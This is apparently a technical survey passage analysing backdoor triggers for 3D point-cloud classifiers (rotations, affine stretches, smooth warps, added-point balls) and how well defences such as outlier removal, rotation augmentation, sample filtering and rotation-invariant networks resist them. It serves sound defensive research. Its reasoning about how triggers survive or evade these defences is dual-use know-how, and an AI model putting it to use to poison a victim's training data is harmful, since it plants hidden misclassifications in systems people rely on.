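An affine trigger does change distances, but only within limits. Let m and M be the smallest and largest singular values of its matrix. Two points that were a distance r apart end up between mr and Mr apart. A point's nearest neighbours may change, so the limits on its score need a short argument. After the transformation, the old neighbours are on average at most Mdᵢ away, and the new nearest neighbours cannot be further away than that. In the other direction, the new neighbours were on average at least dᵢ away beforehand, because no other k points were closer than the old neighbours. The transformation shrinks their distances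 by a factor of m at most. The new score dᵢ′ therefore satisfies

mdᵢ ≤ dᵢ′ ≤ Mdᵢ

The NRBdoor matrix K has stretch factors between 0.83 and 1.16, so two points with equal scores before the transformation can have scores that differ by at most 39% after it. SOR may delete some borderline points that it would otherwise have kept, but points that had close neighbours still have them.

A smooth warp stretches different parts of the object by different amounts. Its derivatives are continuous, so the local stretch has a maximum L on any object of finite size. The first half of the argument above then gives dᵢ′ ≤ Ldᵢ. The second half can fail where the warp folds, but folding brings points closer together, so it does not isolate them.

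A point could still stand out if its surroundings stretched much more than the rest of the object. Before rescaling, IRBA's default settings stretch the thin rod described earlier by a factor of 1.7 in the middle and 3.4 at the ends. SOR may therefore delete more points near the ends of long parts. But the stretch increases gradually along the rod, so a point near the end moves away from its neighbours about as much as they move away from each other. A less smooth deformation could leave single points isolated, which is why MorphNet's training penalises isolated points.

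Statistical outlier removal (SOR) may delete different points from a transformed object than from the original, but it never moves the points it keeps. If it deletes 100 of the 1,024 points of a chair rotated by 10°, the other 924 are still rotated by 10°. A ball trigger, by contrast, consists of a few dozen points at most, and deleting them restores the original object.

### SOR against a ball, a rotation and a warp

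Gao and colleagues applied SOR to the training data of PointNet++ on ModelNet10, with k = 30 and 100 points deleted from each object:

| Trigger | ASR without SOR (%) | ASR with SOR (%) | Clean accuracy without SOR (%) | Clean accuracy with SOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of extra points | 100 | 17.2 | 93.2 | 84.4 |
| 10° rotation | 98.3 | 98.6 | 92.3 | 91.3 |
| IRBA's warp | 98.1 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 92.9 |

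SOR defeated the ball trigger but lowered the victim's clean accuracy by 8.8 points, probably because it removes the ball and leaves the false label. One training object in ten is then an ordinary bed or chair labelled "table", with no trigger for the network to associate with that label. These wrong labels may also explain part of the remaining 17.2% ASR, because the ASR counts every non-table that the network classifies as a table. The rotation and the warp lowered accuracy only slightly because the network can still distinguish the poisoned objects from clean ones.

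Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on ModelNet40 with a stricter filter, using k = 60 and α = 0.5. They applied it to the inputs of PointNet++ networks that already had a backdoor:

| Trigger | ASR without SOR (%) | ASR with SOR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of extra points | 98.9 | 46.5 |
| 10° rotation | 96.7 | 95.5 |
| IRBA | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| IBAPC | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| SPBA | 98.0 | 97.4 |

The two frequency-domain triggers, IBAPC and SPBA, also survived. The experiment does not show how much such a strict filter reduces accuracy on clean objects. Feng and colleagues list the same clean accuracy, to two decimal places, with and without SOR for all five attacks, so they probably did not filter the clean test set.

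Neither experiment included NRBdoor, so the argument that SOR leaves affine triggers in place rests on the bound above and on the fact that SOR doesn't move the points it keeps.

### Why a small k misses the ball

In 2021, Li and colleagues found that SOR barely affected their ball trigger. With PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the ASR was 97.5% without the filter, 98.4% at k = 2, 96.9% at k = 10 and 91.2% at k = 20. This seems to contradict the 17.2% ASR that Gao and colleagues reported for the same network and dataset.

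Li and colleagues use a ball of about 30 points, so at k = 20 all of a point's nearest neighbours can lie inside the ball. The ball's radius is 0.05, so these neighbours are at most 0.1 away. If the points are spread evenly over the ball's surface, the average distance to the 20 nearest is about 0.055. On an object shaped like a sphere of radius 0.5, with about 1,000 points, the same average is about 0.09. SOR would then give the ball's points lower scores than the object's, and would be more likely to delete points from the object.

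Gao and colleagues' ball has only 1% of the points, or about ten. At k = 30, at least 21 of each ball point's neighbours must lie on the object, which raises that point's score. The two results are therefore compatible. A compact ball that stands apart from the object can escape SOR if it has more than k points. Li and colleagues' limit of 5% would allow a ball of 51 points, so a victim would need a k of at least 51 for a ball point's average to include even one object point.

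The filter's other setting, α, may also have mattered. Li and colleagues set it to 1.1, a value they took from earlier work, but describe it as the percentage of points to treat as outliers. If the filter worked that way, SOR deleted only about 11 points per object, too few to remove a 30-point ball at any k. If α multiplied the standard deviation, as in the usual formula, the ball's size better explains why it survived.

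*Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, a more recent paper, tested a wider range of k, from 2 to 65, with the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean. On ModelNet40 with DGCNN, the ball's ASR fell to 50.5% at k = 65, while the ASR of UAtt3D, which respaces the points over the surface, changed only slightly. This confirms that a larger k helps against the ball, but the trigger still worked about half the time.

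Feng and colleagues' result of 46.5% at k = 60 is similar. Their ball has about 31 points, so about half of each ball point's 60 neighbours are also in the ball, which keeps its score low. They also filtered only the inputs of a network that had already learned the trigger, so a few surviving ball points might be enough to activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that a network can learn a single-point trigger, with an ASR of 97.0% on ModelNet10. Gao and colleagues instead filtered the training data, so their network had much less chance to learn the ball.

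### Random sampling and upsampling

Simple random sampling deletes points at random, whatever their scores. On its own, it did little against any of the three triggers in Gao and colleagues' tests with PointNet++ on ModelNet10. The same tests included DUP-Net, a defence that runs SOR and then uses a neural network to add points:

| Defence | Ball ASR (%) | Rotation ASR (%) | IRBA ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
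| None | 100 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Random sampling | 100 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| DUP-Net | 14.4 | 98.7 | 98.3 |

Random sampling fails against a ball trigger because it rarely deletes every point in the ball. If a victim dropped half of the points in each cloud, a ten-point ball would keep five points on average and would vanish completely in only about one in a thousand objects. Random sampling also fails to remove a rotation or a warp, because the remaining points are still rotated or warped.

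DUP-Net's low figure for the ball probably comes from its SOR step, since SOR alone gave a similar 17.2%. Clean accuracy with the ball trigger again fell sharply, to 80.6%, compared with 93.5% for IRBA. Doubling each cloud from 1,024 to 2,048 points changed almost nothing for the rotation and the warp.

*DUP-Net* (2018) aimed to protect trained networks from inputs altered by an attacker at test time, not from backdoors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, explains that such attacks typically create outliers by moving or adding points. DUP-Net removes the outliers and then restores the density, so that the result approximates the original cloud. But a rotated chair already has a clean, plausible surface. The upsampling network fills in that surface at the rotated angle because nothing in the cloud shows that the chair was rotated.

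*DUP-Net* also argues that SOR helps because it is not differentiable, which makes it harder for an attacker to use the network's gradients to design a change that passes through the filter. This does not protect against a fixed rotation or IRBA, because neither uses gradients. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* found that DUP-Net has a weakness even against the attacks it was designed for, because its upsampling network is sensitive to small changes in the points.

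IF-Defense, another method in the survey, also starts with SOR. It then uses a network to estimate the object's surface and spreads the points evenly over it. This should smooth away rough textures, but IF-Defense, like DUP-Net, receives only the transformed object.

### Deleting the points that matter most to the network

A ball can also betray itself by its influence on the network. Fan and colleagues built a defence on this idea, using a saliency map, which scores each point by its importance to the network's decision. The score estimates how the training loss L would change if the point moved towards the centre of the object:

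sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) rᵢ¹⁺ᵝ

Here rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre, and β is a parameter that Fan and colleagues set to 1. Points near the centre contribute little to the object's outline, so moving a point to the centre has roughly the same effect as deleting it. The defence deletes the 35 points with the highest scores.

Fan and colleagues tested outlier removal with PointNet on ModelNet40. It reduced the attack success rate of Xiang and colleagues' added-point trigger, here 32 points on a small sphere, from 89.4% to 25.4%. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give these figures as 82% and 23%.) It reduced NRBdoor's success rate only from 93.44% to 88.39%.

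The defence deletes 35 points, which can include all 32 points of the added-point trigger. NRBdoor's matrix moves every point of the object, so the 989 points that remain still carry the trigger. Deleting the most influential points can weaken the trigger's effect a little, but PointNet's max pooling then takes its largest values from other points that the same matrix has moved.

Feng and colleagues similarly marked the 40 most salient points in red. The ball stood out, while the map for their own patch-based trigger, SPBA, resembled that of a clean network. They did not delete the marked points, so this comparison concerns only whether a person studying the map would notice the trigger.

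### Filtering out whole samples

A victim can instead look for objects that do not match their labels. Li and colleagues tested this on ModelNet10 in three steps:

1. Set aside a trusted, clean dataset. They used a random 20% of ModelNet10 and suggest that a victim could pick such samples by hand.
2. Describe each object with two older, hand-designed shape descriptors, SHOT and GRSD, and train a small classifier on the descriptions.
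3. Apply the classifier to the untrusted data and discard samples whose labels it finds implausible, using a confidence threshold of 0.4.

The filter removed up to 82% of the poisoned samples whose labels the attacker had changed, but only 14% of those from the clean-label attack, in which every label is correct. This suggests that it mainly catches false labels. A dresser labelled "table" still looks like a dresser, whether the attacker has added a ball to it or turned it by 10°, so the filter does not need to find a trigger region.

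Li and colleagues report that the filter catches "up to" 82% of samples from the poison-label attack as a whole, which covers both the ball and the rotation. This figure appears in the first version of their paper and in its later appendix, but neither gives a separate result for rotated samples, and "up to" suggests that 82% was the best result. The filter may well work about equally on both triggers, because SHOT describes the surface around a point relative to that surface's own directions and so changes little when the object turns. Confirming this would require a separate test of the rotation trigger.

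The filter also discards many clean samples, amounting to up to 24% of the whole dataset in Li and colleagues' experiments. At the highest reported removal rates, a training set of 1,000 samples, 50 of them poisoned, would lose 41 poisoned samples and 240 clean ones. Nine poisoned samples would remain among 719, which lowers the poisoning rate from 5% to about 1.3%. That may not be low enough to stop the attack, since a 10° rotation still had an ASR of 78% to 91% at a poisoning rate of 2% in Bian and colleagues' experiments on ModelNet40. Li and colleagues do not report the ASR after retraining on the filtered data.

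Newer detectors look for unusual behaviour in the network instead. PointCRT corrupts each sample in various ways and checks whether the network's predictions hold up abnormally well or badly. FLARE compares the activations inside the network, splits the training samples into two groups and treats the more stable group as poisoned. Feng and colleagues tried both on ModelNet40. They report F1 scores for PointCRT, which combine the share of poisoned samples it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

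| Trigger | PointCRT, F1 score (%) | FLARE, poisoned samples caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of extra points | 95.9 | 56.9 |
| 10° rotation | 72.9 | 62.0 |
| IBAPC | 92.8 | 38.0 |

PointCRT recognised IBAPC almost as well as the ball trigger, although IBAPC adds no points and SOR hardly affects it. FLARE caught a larger share of the rotated samples than of those with a ball, but only 48.0% of the IRBA samples and 29.8% of the SPBA samples. Feng and colleagues report only the share of poisoned samples that FLARE caught, not how many clean samples it wrongly flagged.

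Catching some of the poisoned samples does not necessarily stop the attack. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* used another detector, based on spectral signatures, to remove suspicious samples from the training data. UAtt3D still had an ASR of 87.2% after the model was retrained on the remaining samples.

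## Why rotation augmentation weakens an orientation trigger, and what survives it

Outlier removal fails against a rotated object because it doesn't move the points it keeps. Rotation augmentation moves them, but without returning the object to its standard pose. The victim rotates every training object by a random angle and keeps its label, so many clean objects end up in the same pose as the poisoned ones and the pose no longer predicts the target label.

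### How random turns hide a fixed one

In a short experiment, Gao and colleagues poisoned the data with a 10° rotation and added random rotation during training. The attack success rate was 97.5% when the random angles went up to 10°, 11.7% when they went up to 20°, and 3.4% when they covered the full circle.

In the 20° case, suppose that 100 of 1,000 training objects are poisoned and that the trigger and the random turns share an axis. The random turns spread the 900 clean objects evenly from 0° to 20°. The poisoned objects start at 10°, so the same turns spread them from 10° to 30°.

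| Final angle | Clean objects per degree | Poisoned objects per degree | More likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 45 | 0 | True label |
| 10° to 20° | 45 | 5 | True label |
| 20° to 30° | 0 | 5 | Target label |

A triggered test object is rotated by 10°. Just above that angle, clean objects outnumber poisoned ones nine to one, and just below it, all objects are clean. A network that minimises its loss therefore predicts the true label.

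Within the overlap, the ratio of clean to poisoned samples depends only on the poisoning rate ρ and equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 19 to 1 at a rate of 5% and 49 to 1 at 2%. Poisoned samples would outnumber clean ones there only if the attacker poisoned more than half of the training set.

Augmentation that rotates each object by a uniformly random angle from the full circle removes the trigger completely. Adding the trigger's 10° to a uniformly random angle gives another uniformly random angle, so clean and poisoned objects have the same spread of poses, and the poisoned samples become ordinary labelling mistakes.

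All this assumes that the victim also rotates the poisoned objects at random. Gao and colleagues' training formula applies preprocessing to every sample, and their full-circle result is consistent with this assumption. If the 100 poisoned objects had stayed at exactly 10°, they would have far outnumbered the clean objects at that angle, with only 2.5 per degree, and the network could have learned the trigger easily.

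Even when augmentation weakens the trigger, the false labels on the poisoned samples still reduce clean accuracy somewhat. When Feng and colleagues added random rotation about the trigger's axis, the clean accuracy of the network with the rotation trigger fell from 89.6% to 86.8%. With IRBA's warp, which survived the same augmentation, clean accuracy stayed at about 90.5%. A network that can still recognise the poisoned samples can learn their false labels separately from its ordinary classes.

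### When the range stops at the trigger angle

The 10° range is harder to interpret. With it, clean objects span 0° to 10° and poisoned ones 10° to 20°, so a triggered test object lies exactly on the boundary between the two. Gao and colleagues take their 97.5% result as a sign that the augmentation has to cover the trigger's rotation.

In later experiments, however, random rotations of up to 10° about the z-axis reduced the ASR to 7.7% in Feng and colleagues' test and to 0.0% in *iBA*. Feng and colleagues don't say whether "up to 10°" means 0° to 10° or −10° to 10°.

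The calculation supports the later results whether the range is 0° to 10° or −10° to 10°. A network that measures angles imprecisely mixes the objects on both sides of the boundary. With a range of 0° to 10°, there are 90 clean objects per degree on one side and 10 poisoned ones per degree on the other, so the network should favour the true label by nine to one. With a range of −10° to 10°, the ratio should be about 4.5 to one. Gao and colleagues' 97.5% is therefore the surprising figure, and it is weak evidence that a 10° range leaves the trigger intact.

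A narrow range has another weakness, which these tests would miss because they activate the backdoor at its original 10°. In the 20° example, half of the poisoned objects end up between 20° and 30°, where there are no clean ones, so the network can learn to associate this band with the target label. An attacker might then succeed by turning the test object by 25° instead of 10°. Random turns over the full circle avoid this because they leave no band without clean objects.

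### The random turns need the right axis

In 2021, Li and colleagues used a 10° rotation about the z-axis as their trigger and augmented the training data with rotations of up to 30° about the y-axis. The trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on ModelNet10 with PointNet++ fell only from 95.2% to 89.8%. The same augmentation lowered the ASR of their ball trigger from 97.5% to 91.1%, so the small loss probably has little to do with orientation. They report that random rotation about the z-axis defeats the rotation trigger, but they give no figure.

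The difference is due to how the rotations combine. If both turns are about z, their angles add up, and a poisoned object can land in exactly the same pose as a clean one. If the random turn is about y, every poisoned pose stays at least 10° from the nearest clean pose, however far the victim turns the objects.

If y is the vertical axis, the victim's augmentation spins the chairs on the floor. Clean chairs stay upright, and poisoned ones still lean by 10°, although the direction of the lean changes.

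The axis names are a source of confusion, because most of these papers don't say which axis is vertical:

- Li and colleagues probably use y. They describe rotation about y as the typical augmentation, and the standard PointNet recipe turns objects about the vertical. Their example of a car tilting slightly upwards also fits a trigger about a horizontal z-axis.
- Gao and colleagues do not identify the vertical axis, but they follow Li and colleagues in building their datasets, so they probably use y as well.
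- Feng and colleagues, *iBA* and *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* also use a trigger about z without saying whether z is vertical.

PointNet's training recipe randomly rotates objects only about the vertical axis, so an attacker can get around it by tilting the object instead. Li and colleagues' trigger does this if their z-axis is horizontal, and it would then remain largely intact. Random rotation about all three axes also defends against tilting if the range of angles is wide enough.

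Three retests of the 10° trigger confirm that rotation is the augmentation that matters:

| Retest | No augmentation, ASR (%) | Rotation (%) | Scaling (%) | Shift (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iBA*, DGCNN, ModelNet10 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Feng and colleagues, PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 96.7 | 7.7 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 89.8 | 2.7 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.3 |

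The most recent of these, from 2026, does not state the range or axis of its random rotation. The drop from 89.83% to 2.66% suggests that the rotation covered the trigger's orientation. Shifting an object or resizing it equally along every axis does not change the direction it faces. Noise moves individual points, but its effect on the orientation mostly averages out over 1,024 points.

Three-axis rotation gave less consistent results. With angles of up to 10° about each axis, the ASR was 0.0% in *iBA* but 30.5% in Feng and colleagues' test, four times their figure for rotation about z alone. The trigger is again at the edge of the range, so the outcome may depend on small details of training.

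### Why rotations cannot imitate a stretch

An affine trigger changes the object's proportions or angles. No rotation can produce or undo this change, because multiplying the trigger's matrix by a rotation does not change its singular values.

The network can therefore still distinguish poisoned objects from clean ones, but random rotation makes this harder. It has to recognise skewed corners in any pose, whereas with a fixed pose it could detect a slanted side panel at a particular angle.

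In Fan and colleagues' test with PointNet and MeshCNN, random rotation and scaling lowered NRBdoor's ASR by only about 5%. *iBA* claims instead that rotation augmentation easily nullifies the attack, but it reports no test of NRBdoor. Yang and colleagues say only that augmentation can weaken the attack.

The geometry and the only measurement both support Fan and colleagues, but the measurement is weak. They don't give the range of the random rotation, and a range of only a few degrees would prove little. MeshCNN is also a poor test of rotation augmentation, because its usual inputs do not change when an object turns, so PointNet is the only informative case. A better experiment would train PointNet on full three-axis rotations and then measure NRBdoor's ASR.

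### How the smooth warp holds up

IRBA bends different parts of an object differently, so a rotation cannot reproduce it either. Gao and colleagues first combined SOR with random rotation of up to 20° about z, on four networks and three datasets. The plain rotation trigger scored between 4.2% and 14.8% in all twelve combinations. IRBA scored above 83% in eleven of them and 73.3% with PointCNN on ModelNet10.

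Gao and colleagues obtained similar results when they also deleted points at random. With PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the ASR was 10.0% for the rotation trigger and 81.1% for IRBA. When they added DUP-Net's upsampling to SOR and rotation, the rotation trigger's ASR recovered to 39.5%. Upsampling shouldn't affect the balance between clean and poisoned poses, and they give no reason for the increase.

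IRBA is more vulnerable to rotation about all three axes:

| Test | No rotation, IRBA's ASR (%) | One axis (%) | Three axes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, PointNet++, ModelNet10, after SOR | 97.2 | 96.6 | 72.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 92.8 |
| *iBA*, DGCNN, ModelNet10 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |

The three-axis range was 360° in the first test and 10° in the other two. The first test applied the three-axis rotation in addition to the rotation about z.

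The way IRBA builds its trigger suggests an explanation. At each anchor, it turns the object by 5° about x, then y, then z, which combine into a turn of just under 9° about a slanted axis. Random rotation about z cannot reproduce that turn, for the same reason that rotation about y could not reproduce Li and colleagues' trigger. Random rotation about all three axes can reproduce it, so the network then has to rely on the change in shape.

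Full three-axis rotation also makes every object harder to learn, which could lower the ASR by itself. In Gao and colleagues' test, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9% at the same step. But harder learning cannot be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues saw the ASR drop by about five points with no fall in clean accuracy.

Gao and colleagues continued to add augmentations one after another:

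| Preprocessing during training | Clean accuracy (%) | IRBA's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.1 |
| SOR | 92.9 | 97.2 |
| Also rotation about z, up to 20° | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Also rotation about three axes, up to 360° | 89.9 | 72.4 |
| Also scaling by 0.5 to 1.5 | 91.2 | 63.1 |
| Also shifts of up to 0.1 | 90.2 | 60.4 |
| Also removal of up to 20% of the points | 90.4 | 52.1 |
| Also random noise on each point | 90.7 | 47.5 |

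The full set lowers the victim's clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and the attack still works on nearly half of the objects. The plain rotation trigger worked on 9.1% under the same conditions.

Each row of the table includes all the earlier changes, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one of them. Feng and colleagues tested augmentations separately. Random noise weakened IRBA most, lowering the ASR from 98.3% to 90.0%, while scaling and shifts had almost no effect. Noise probably matters more for a warp than for a rotation because it blurs the fine differences in shape that the network needs.

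The pattern was similar on real scans. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* repeated the sequence with PointNet on objects from KITTI, a collection of laser scans recorded from a car. The rotation trigger fell from 61.7% after SOR to 1.0% once random rotation was added. IRBA barely changed with rotation about one axis, dropped from 70.7% to 50.3% with rotation about three, and ended at 21.6% with every step applied. That final figure may be lower partly because this test removed up to half of the points instead of a fifth.

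The defence also reduced clean accuracy more on KITTI. With IRBA, it fell from 86.2% to 80.4%, and nearly all of that loss came with three-axis rotation. The paper's own attack shifts reflection intensity instead of moving points. Geometric augmentation does not affect that kind of trigger, and the attack's ASR stayed above 98% throughout.

### Training on similar warps

A victim who knows about IRBA could add warps as an augmentation, so that clean objects are warped too. Gao and colleagues tried two versions of this, with random angles, scales and numbers of anchors.

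The first version gives all the transformed copies equal weight. As the bandwidth formula showed, the warp then reduces to one rotation and one scaling of the whole object. Rescaling removes the scaling, so this version is in effect another form of rotation augmentation. IRBA's ASR stayed between 89.2% and 98.1%, good evidence that the network had learned more than an orientation.

The second version uses IRBA's own Gaussian weights, with a random bandwidth between 0.1 and 0.9. It works better, especially with wide ranges:

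| Largest random angle | Random scale | IRBA's ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1 to 5 | 81.3 to 90.9 | 92.0 to 93.3 |
| 10° | 1 to 10 | 55.4 to 79.8 | 91.7 to 93.1 |

Each row covers five limits on the number of anchors, from 2 to 32. All five results with the wider ranges are lower than all five with the narrower ones. This difference resembles the boundary problem with rotation. IRBA uses an angle of 5° and a scale of 5, which lie at the edge of the narrower ranges and well inside the wider ones.

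Even the best setting left the attack success rate at 55.4%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the victim's warps differ from the attacker's because the victim doesn't know the exact parameters. A random warp resembles the trigger only if its angle, scale, bandwidth and anchors are all similar, so few clean objects end up looking like triggered ones.

Random warps also hide a warp trigger less completely than a full circle of random rotations hides a fixed turn. A fixed turn followed by a uniformly random turn is still a uniformly random turn, but a fixed warp followed by a random warp usually deforms the object more than the random warp alone. The poisoned objects therefore still differ from the clean ones on average, even if the victim chooses exactly the right kind of warp.

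### A mesh network that cannot see the turn

Rotation augmentation trains a network to give the same output however its input is rotated. Some networks do this by design, so an orientation trigger should fail on them regardless of how the victim trains them.

Fan and colleagues used ten random rotations as triggers on MeshCNN, and the attack success rate averaged 8.26%, ranging from 4.55% to 12.88%. They conclude that plain rotation cannot implant a backdoor in a mesh network and that the trigger needs added distortion, but they do not explain why rotation fails.

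MeshCNN's standard inputs are the likely reason. The network represents each edge by the angle between its two neighbouring faces, the angle opposite the edge in each face, and two ratios of lengths. Rotation changes none of these numbers. A rotated mesh labelled with the target class therefore gives MeshCNN the same input as the original mesh with its true label, so the network has no trigger to learn.

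The lowest result supports this explanation. Fan and colleagues count all test objects, including those already in the target class. Their other detailed experiments with MeshCNN use Cubes, which has 22 classes, so each class is 4.55% of the objects. If they used Cubes here too, a trigger with no effect would score 4.55%. The higher scores could come from the false labels, which make the network choose the target class too often.

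Their conclusion about mesh networks in general is too broad because it rests only on MeshCNN, whose inputs don't change when the mesh is rotated. A mesh network that takes raw coordinates as input could learn an orientation trigger just as PointNet does. NRBdoor works on MeshCNN because stretching and shearing change the angles and length ratios that the network uses.

### Rotation-invariant networks for point clouds

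Several point-cloud networks follow the same principle as MeshCNN. RIConv and its successors, RIConv++ and RISurConv, replace raw coordinates with features measured against local reference axes that turn with the object. Vector Neurons (VN) instead use 3D vectors that rotate with the object as internal features, and produce a final output that does not depend on the rotation.

If a network f satisfies f(XA) = f(X) for every rotation A, it always gives a rotated object the same label as the original, however much its training data is poisoned. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested how close real networks come to this by measuring how far each network's internal representation of an object drifted as the object's rotation about the vertical axis increased from 80° to 120°. On ModelNet40, the drift was 0.259 for PointNet and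 0.169 for DGCNN, but statistically indistinguishable from zero for RIConv and RIConv++. The two VN networks were just as stable.

They did not test backdoors, so the protection against an orientation trigger rests only on the mathematics. Invariance to rotation does not guarantee protection against the other triggers. Affine maps and smooth warps change distances and angles within the object, which an invariant network measures. Such a network might learn these triggers more easily, because its features do not vary with pose.

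Invariance also tends to cost accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues trained all the networks on ten classes of ModelNet40 and tested them on clean objects and on a separate set of corrupted ones:

| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | Accuracy on clean objects (%) | Accuracy on corrupted objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | None | 89.9 | 66.3 |
| VN-PointNet | Features rotate with the object | 87.7 | 60.1 |
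| DGCNN | None | 93.4 | 80.6 |
| VN-DGCNN | Features rotate with the object | 87.4 | 64.6 |
| RIConv++ | Rotation-invariant features | 90.1 | 77.5 |

The fairest comparisons are between networks of the same basic design. Switching to the VN version lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points for PointNet and 6.0 for DGCNN. Rotation-invariant networks are also sensitive to noise, because displacing a few points slightly can swing a local reference axis. Under noise on ModelNet40, RIConv++'s internal representation shifted about five times as far as DGCNN's.

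### Aligning the pose first

A victim can also keep an ordinary network and rotate every object to a standard pose beforehand, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the perpendicular direction in which they spread most, and these are lined up with the coordinate axes. Rotating an object rotates these directions with it, so a chair ends up in the same pose whether or not it was rotated.

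PCA alignment works less well for some shapes. Each principal direction can point either way, and a square table has two horizontal directions with equal spread, so small differences in sampling can change the alignment. Chowdhury and colleagues found that PCA alignment is as sensitive to noise as the invariant networks are.

Alignment does not undo a stretch. A stronger version that also rescaled the object to have equal spread along all three principal directions would cancel any affine trigger up to a rotation, but it would also erase real differences in proportion, such as between a tall cabinet and a low bench. A smooth warp would survive both versions, because no single matrix can reverse it.

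### Learning invariance during training

The victim may be able to avoid losing accuracy by training an ordinary network for rotation invariance instead of using one that is invariant by design. Chowdhury and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises changes in a network's description of an object after a random rotation, added noise or the removal of hidden points. Clean accuracy rose slightly for DGCNN, from 93.4% to 94.1%, and from 89.9% to 93.5% for PointNet. On test objects corrupted by rotation, the best ordinary network trained this way reached 88.5%, while RIConv++, which is rotation-invariant by design, reached 90.0% with the same training.

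For each object, *ART-Point* (2022) searches for the rotation that most harms the network's prediction, then trains the network on the object in that pose. It argues against rotation-invariant descriptors because they may prevent a network from learning features that help tell classes apart.

This search could be useful against a backdoor. In a poisoned network, the rotation that most harms the classification of a clean chair may well be the trigger, since it changes the predicted label to the target. Training would then include correctly labelled chairs in the trigger pose, where the attacker needs there to be none. However, the victim doesn't know which labels are false, so the method would also search for rotations that stop poisoned samples from receiving the target label, and it would train the network to keep that label in those poses. Only an experiment on poisoned data could show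 which effect is stronger.

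## How imperceptibility to people is measured

Some papers call a trigger imperceptible because the geometric distance between the altered cloud and the original is small. Others show clouds to people and ask them to rate the clouds or choose between them. The two methods often give conflicting results, and few of the viewer studies ask people to tell altered objects from clean ones.

### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

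Both distances start from nearest neighbours. For each point x of the original cloud X, find the nearest point of the altered cloud Y and call the distance to it d(x, Y). Then do the same from Y to X. Chamfer distance (CD) averages these distances, usually after squaring them:

CD(X, Y) = average of d(x, Y)² over X + average of d(y, X)² over Y

Hausdorff distance (HD) keeps only the largest one:

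HD(X, Y) = the larger of max d(x, Y) and max d(y, X)

Some versions of Chamfer distance leave out the squares or average the two directions instead of adding them. For example, take four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Change | New positions | CD without squares | CD with squares | HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves by 0.1 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| The last point moves by 0.4 | 0, 1, 2, 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
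| Every point moves by 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If distances are not squared, many small movements and one larger movement can give the same Chamfer score. Squaring gives the larger movement more weight, which fits *iBA*'s description of Chamfer distance as sensitive to outliers but robust against small perturbations. In the last row, every point moves by one unit, but three of them land where another point used to be, so only the two ends add to the score.

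### Turning a cylinder, bending a rod

A cylinder is an extreme case of this effect. Suppose it has a radius of 0.5 and consists of rings of 36 points, 10° apart, and the attacker turns it by 10° about its own axis. Each point moves by 0.087 and lands exactly where its neighbour was, so both distances are zero even though every point has moved. A viewer would see no change either.

Real clouds have randomly placed points, so the Chamfer distance does not fall to zero. If n points lie at random on a surface of area A, the squared distance from any spot on the surface to the nearest point averages A/(πn). Two separate samples of the same surface therefore have a Chamfer distance of about 2A/(πn). For 1,024 points on the side of a cylinder with radius 0.5 and height 1, this is about 0.002, or 0.2 in the units of 10⁻² that most papers use. Turning the cylinder by 10° about its axis gives about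 the same score as sampling it again.

Gao and colleagues report scores of 0.12 to 0.14 for a 10° rotation, but resampling a surface of area 2 would give 0.12 with no attack.

Neither distance distinguishes a change of pose from a change of shape. For example, a straight rod turned by 5° about its middle stays straight, with one end raised and the other lowered, while a rod bent at the middle so that both ends rise by 5° becomes a shallow V. Both get the same score when compared with the original rod, because the V is the turned rod with its lowered half reflected across the line of the original, and this reflection does not change any point's distance from the original points.

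A better procedure would find the rotation that brings the altered cloud closest to the original. The angle of that rotation measures the change of pose, and the distance that remains measures the change of shape. A 10° rotation trigger would have an angle of 10° and no remaining distance, whereas the V would have a positive remaining distance in any pose.

### Measures beyond nearest neighbours

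Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, pairs each point of one cloud with a different point of the other so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. In the last row of the table above, the average distance is 1 because no point can be paired twice. The measure therefore captures differences in density that Chamfer distance can miss. When Bian and colleagues added it to the training loss of their autoencoder in *iBA*, the Wasserstein score fell from 1.41 to 0.81, while the Chamfer score fell only from 0.21 to 0.20.

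A larger Wasserstein score does not always mean a more visible change. The attack in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* moves no points, yet on ModelNet10 it scored 2.92, compared with 1.37 for IRBA's warp and 0.19 for a rotation. Its whole score must come from the extra values it shifts, which an ordinary picture of the points would not show.

Recent work on fooling trained networks at test time uses more measures. In *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (2025), Tang, Du and colleagues list six: Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance, earth mover's distance, the length of the displacement, the change in curvature, and geometric regularity. They argue that constraints on straight-line distances don't account for an object being a surface. Their method divides space into small tetrahedra and limits how far each point moves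 relative to the corners of its tetrahedron.

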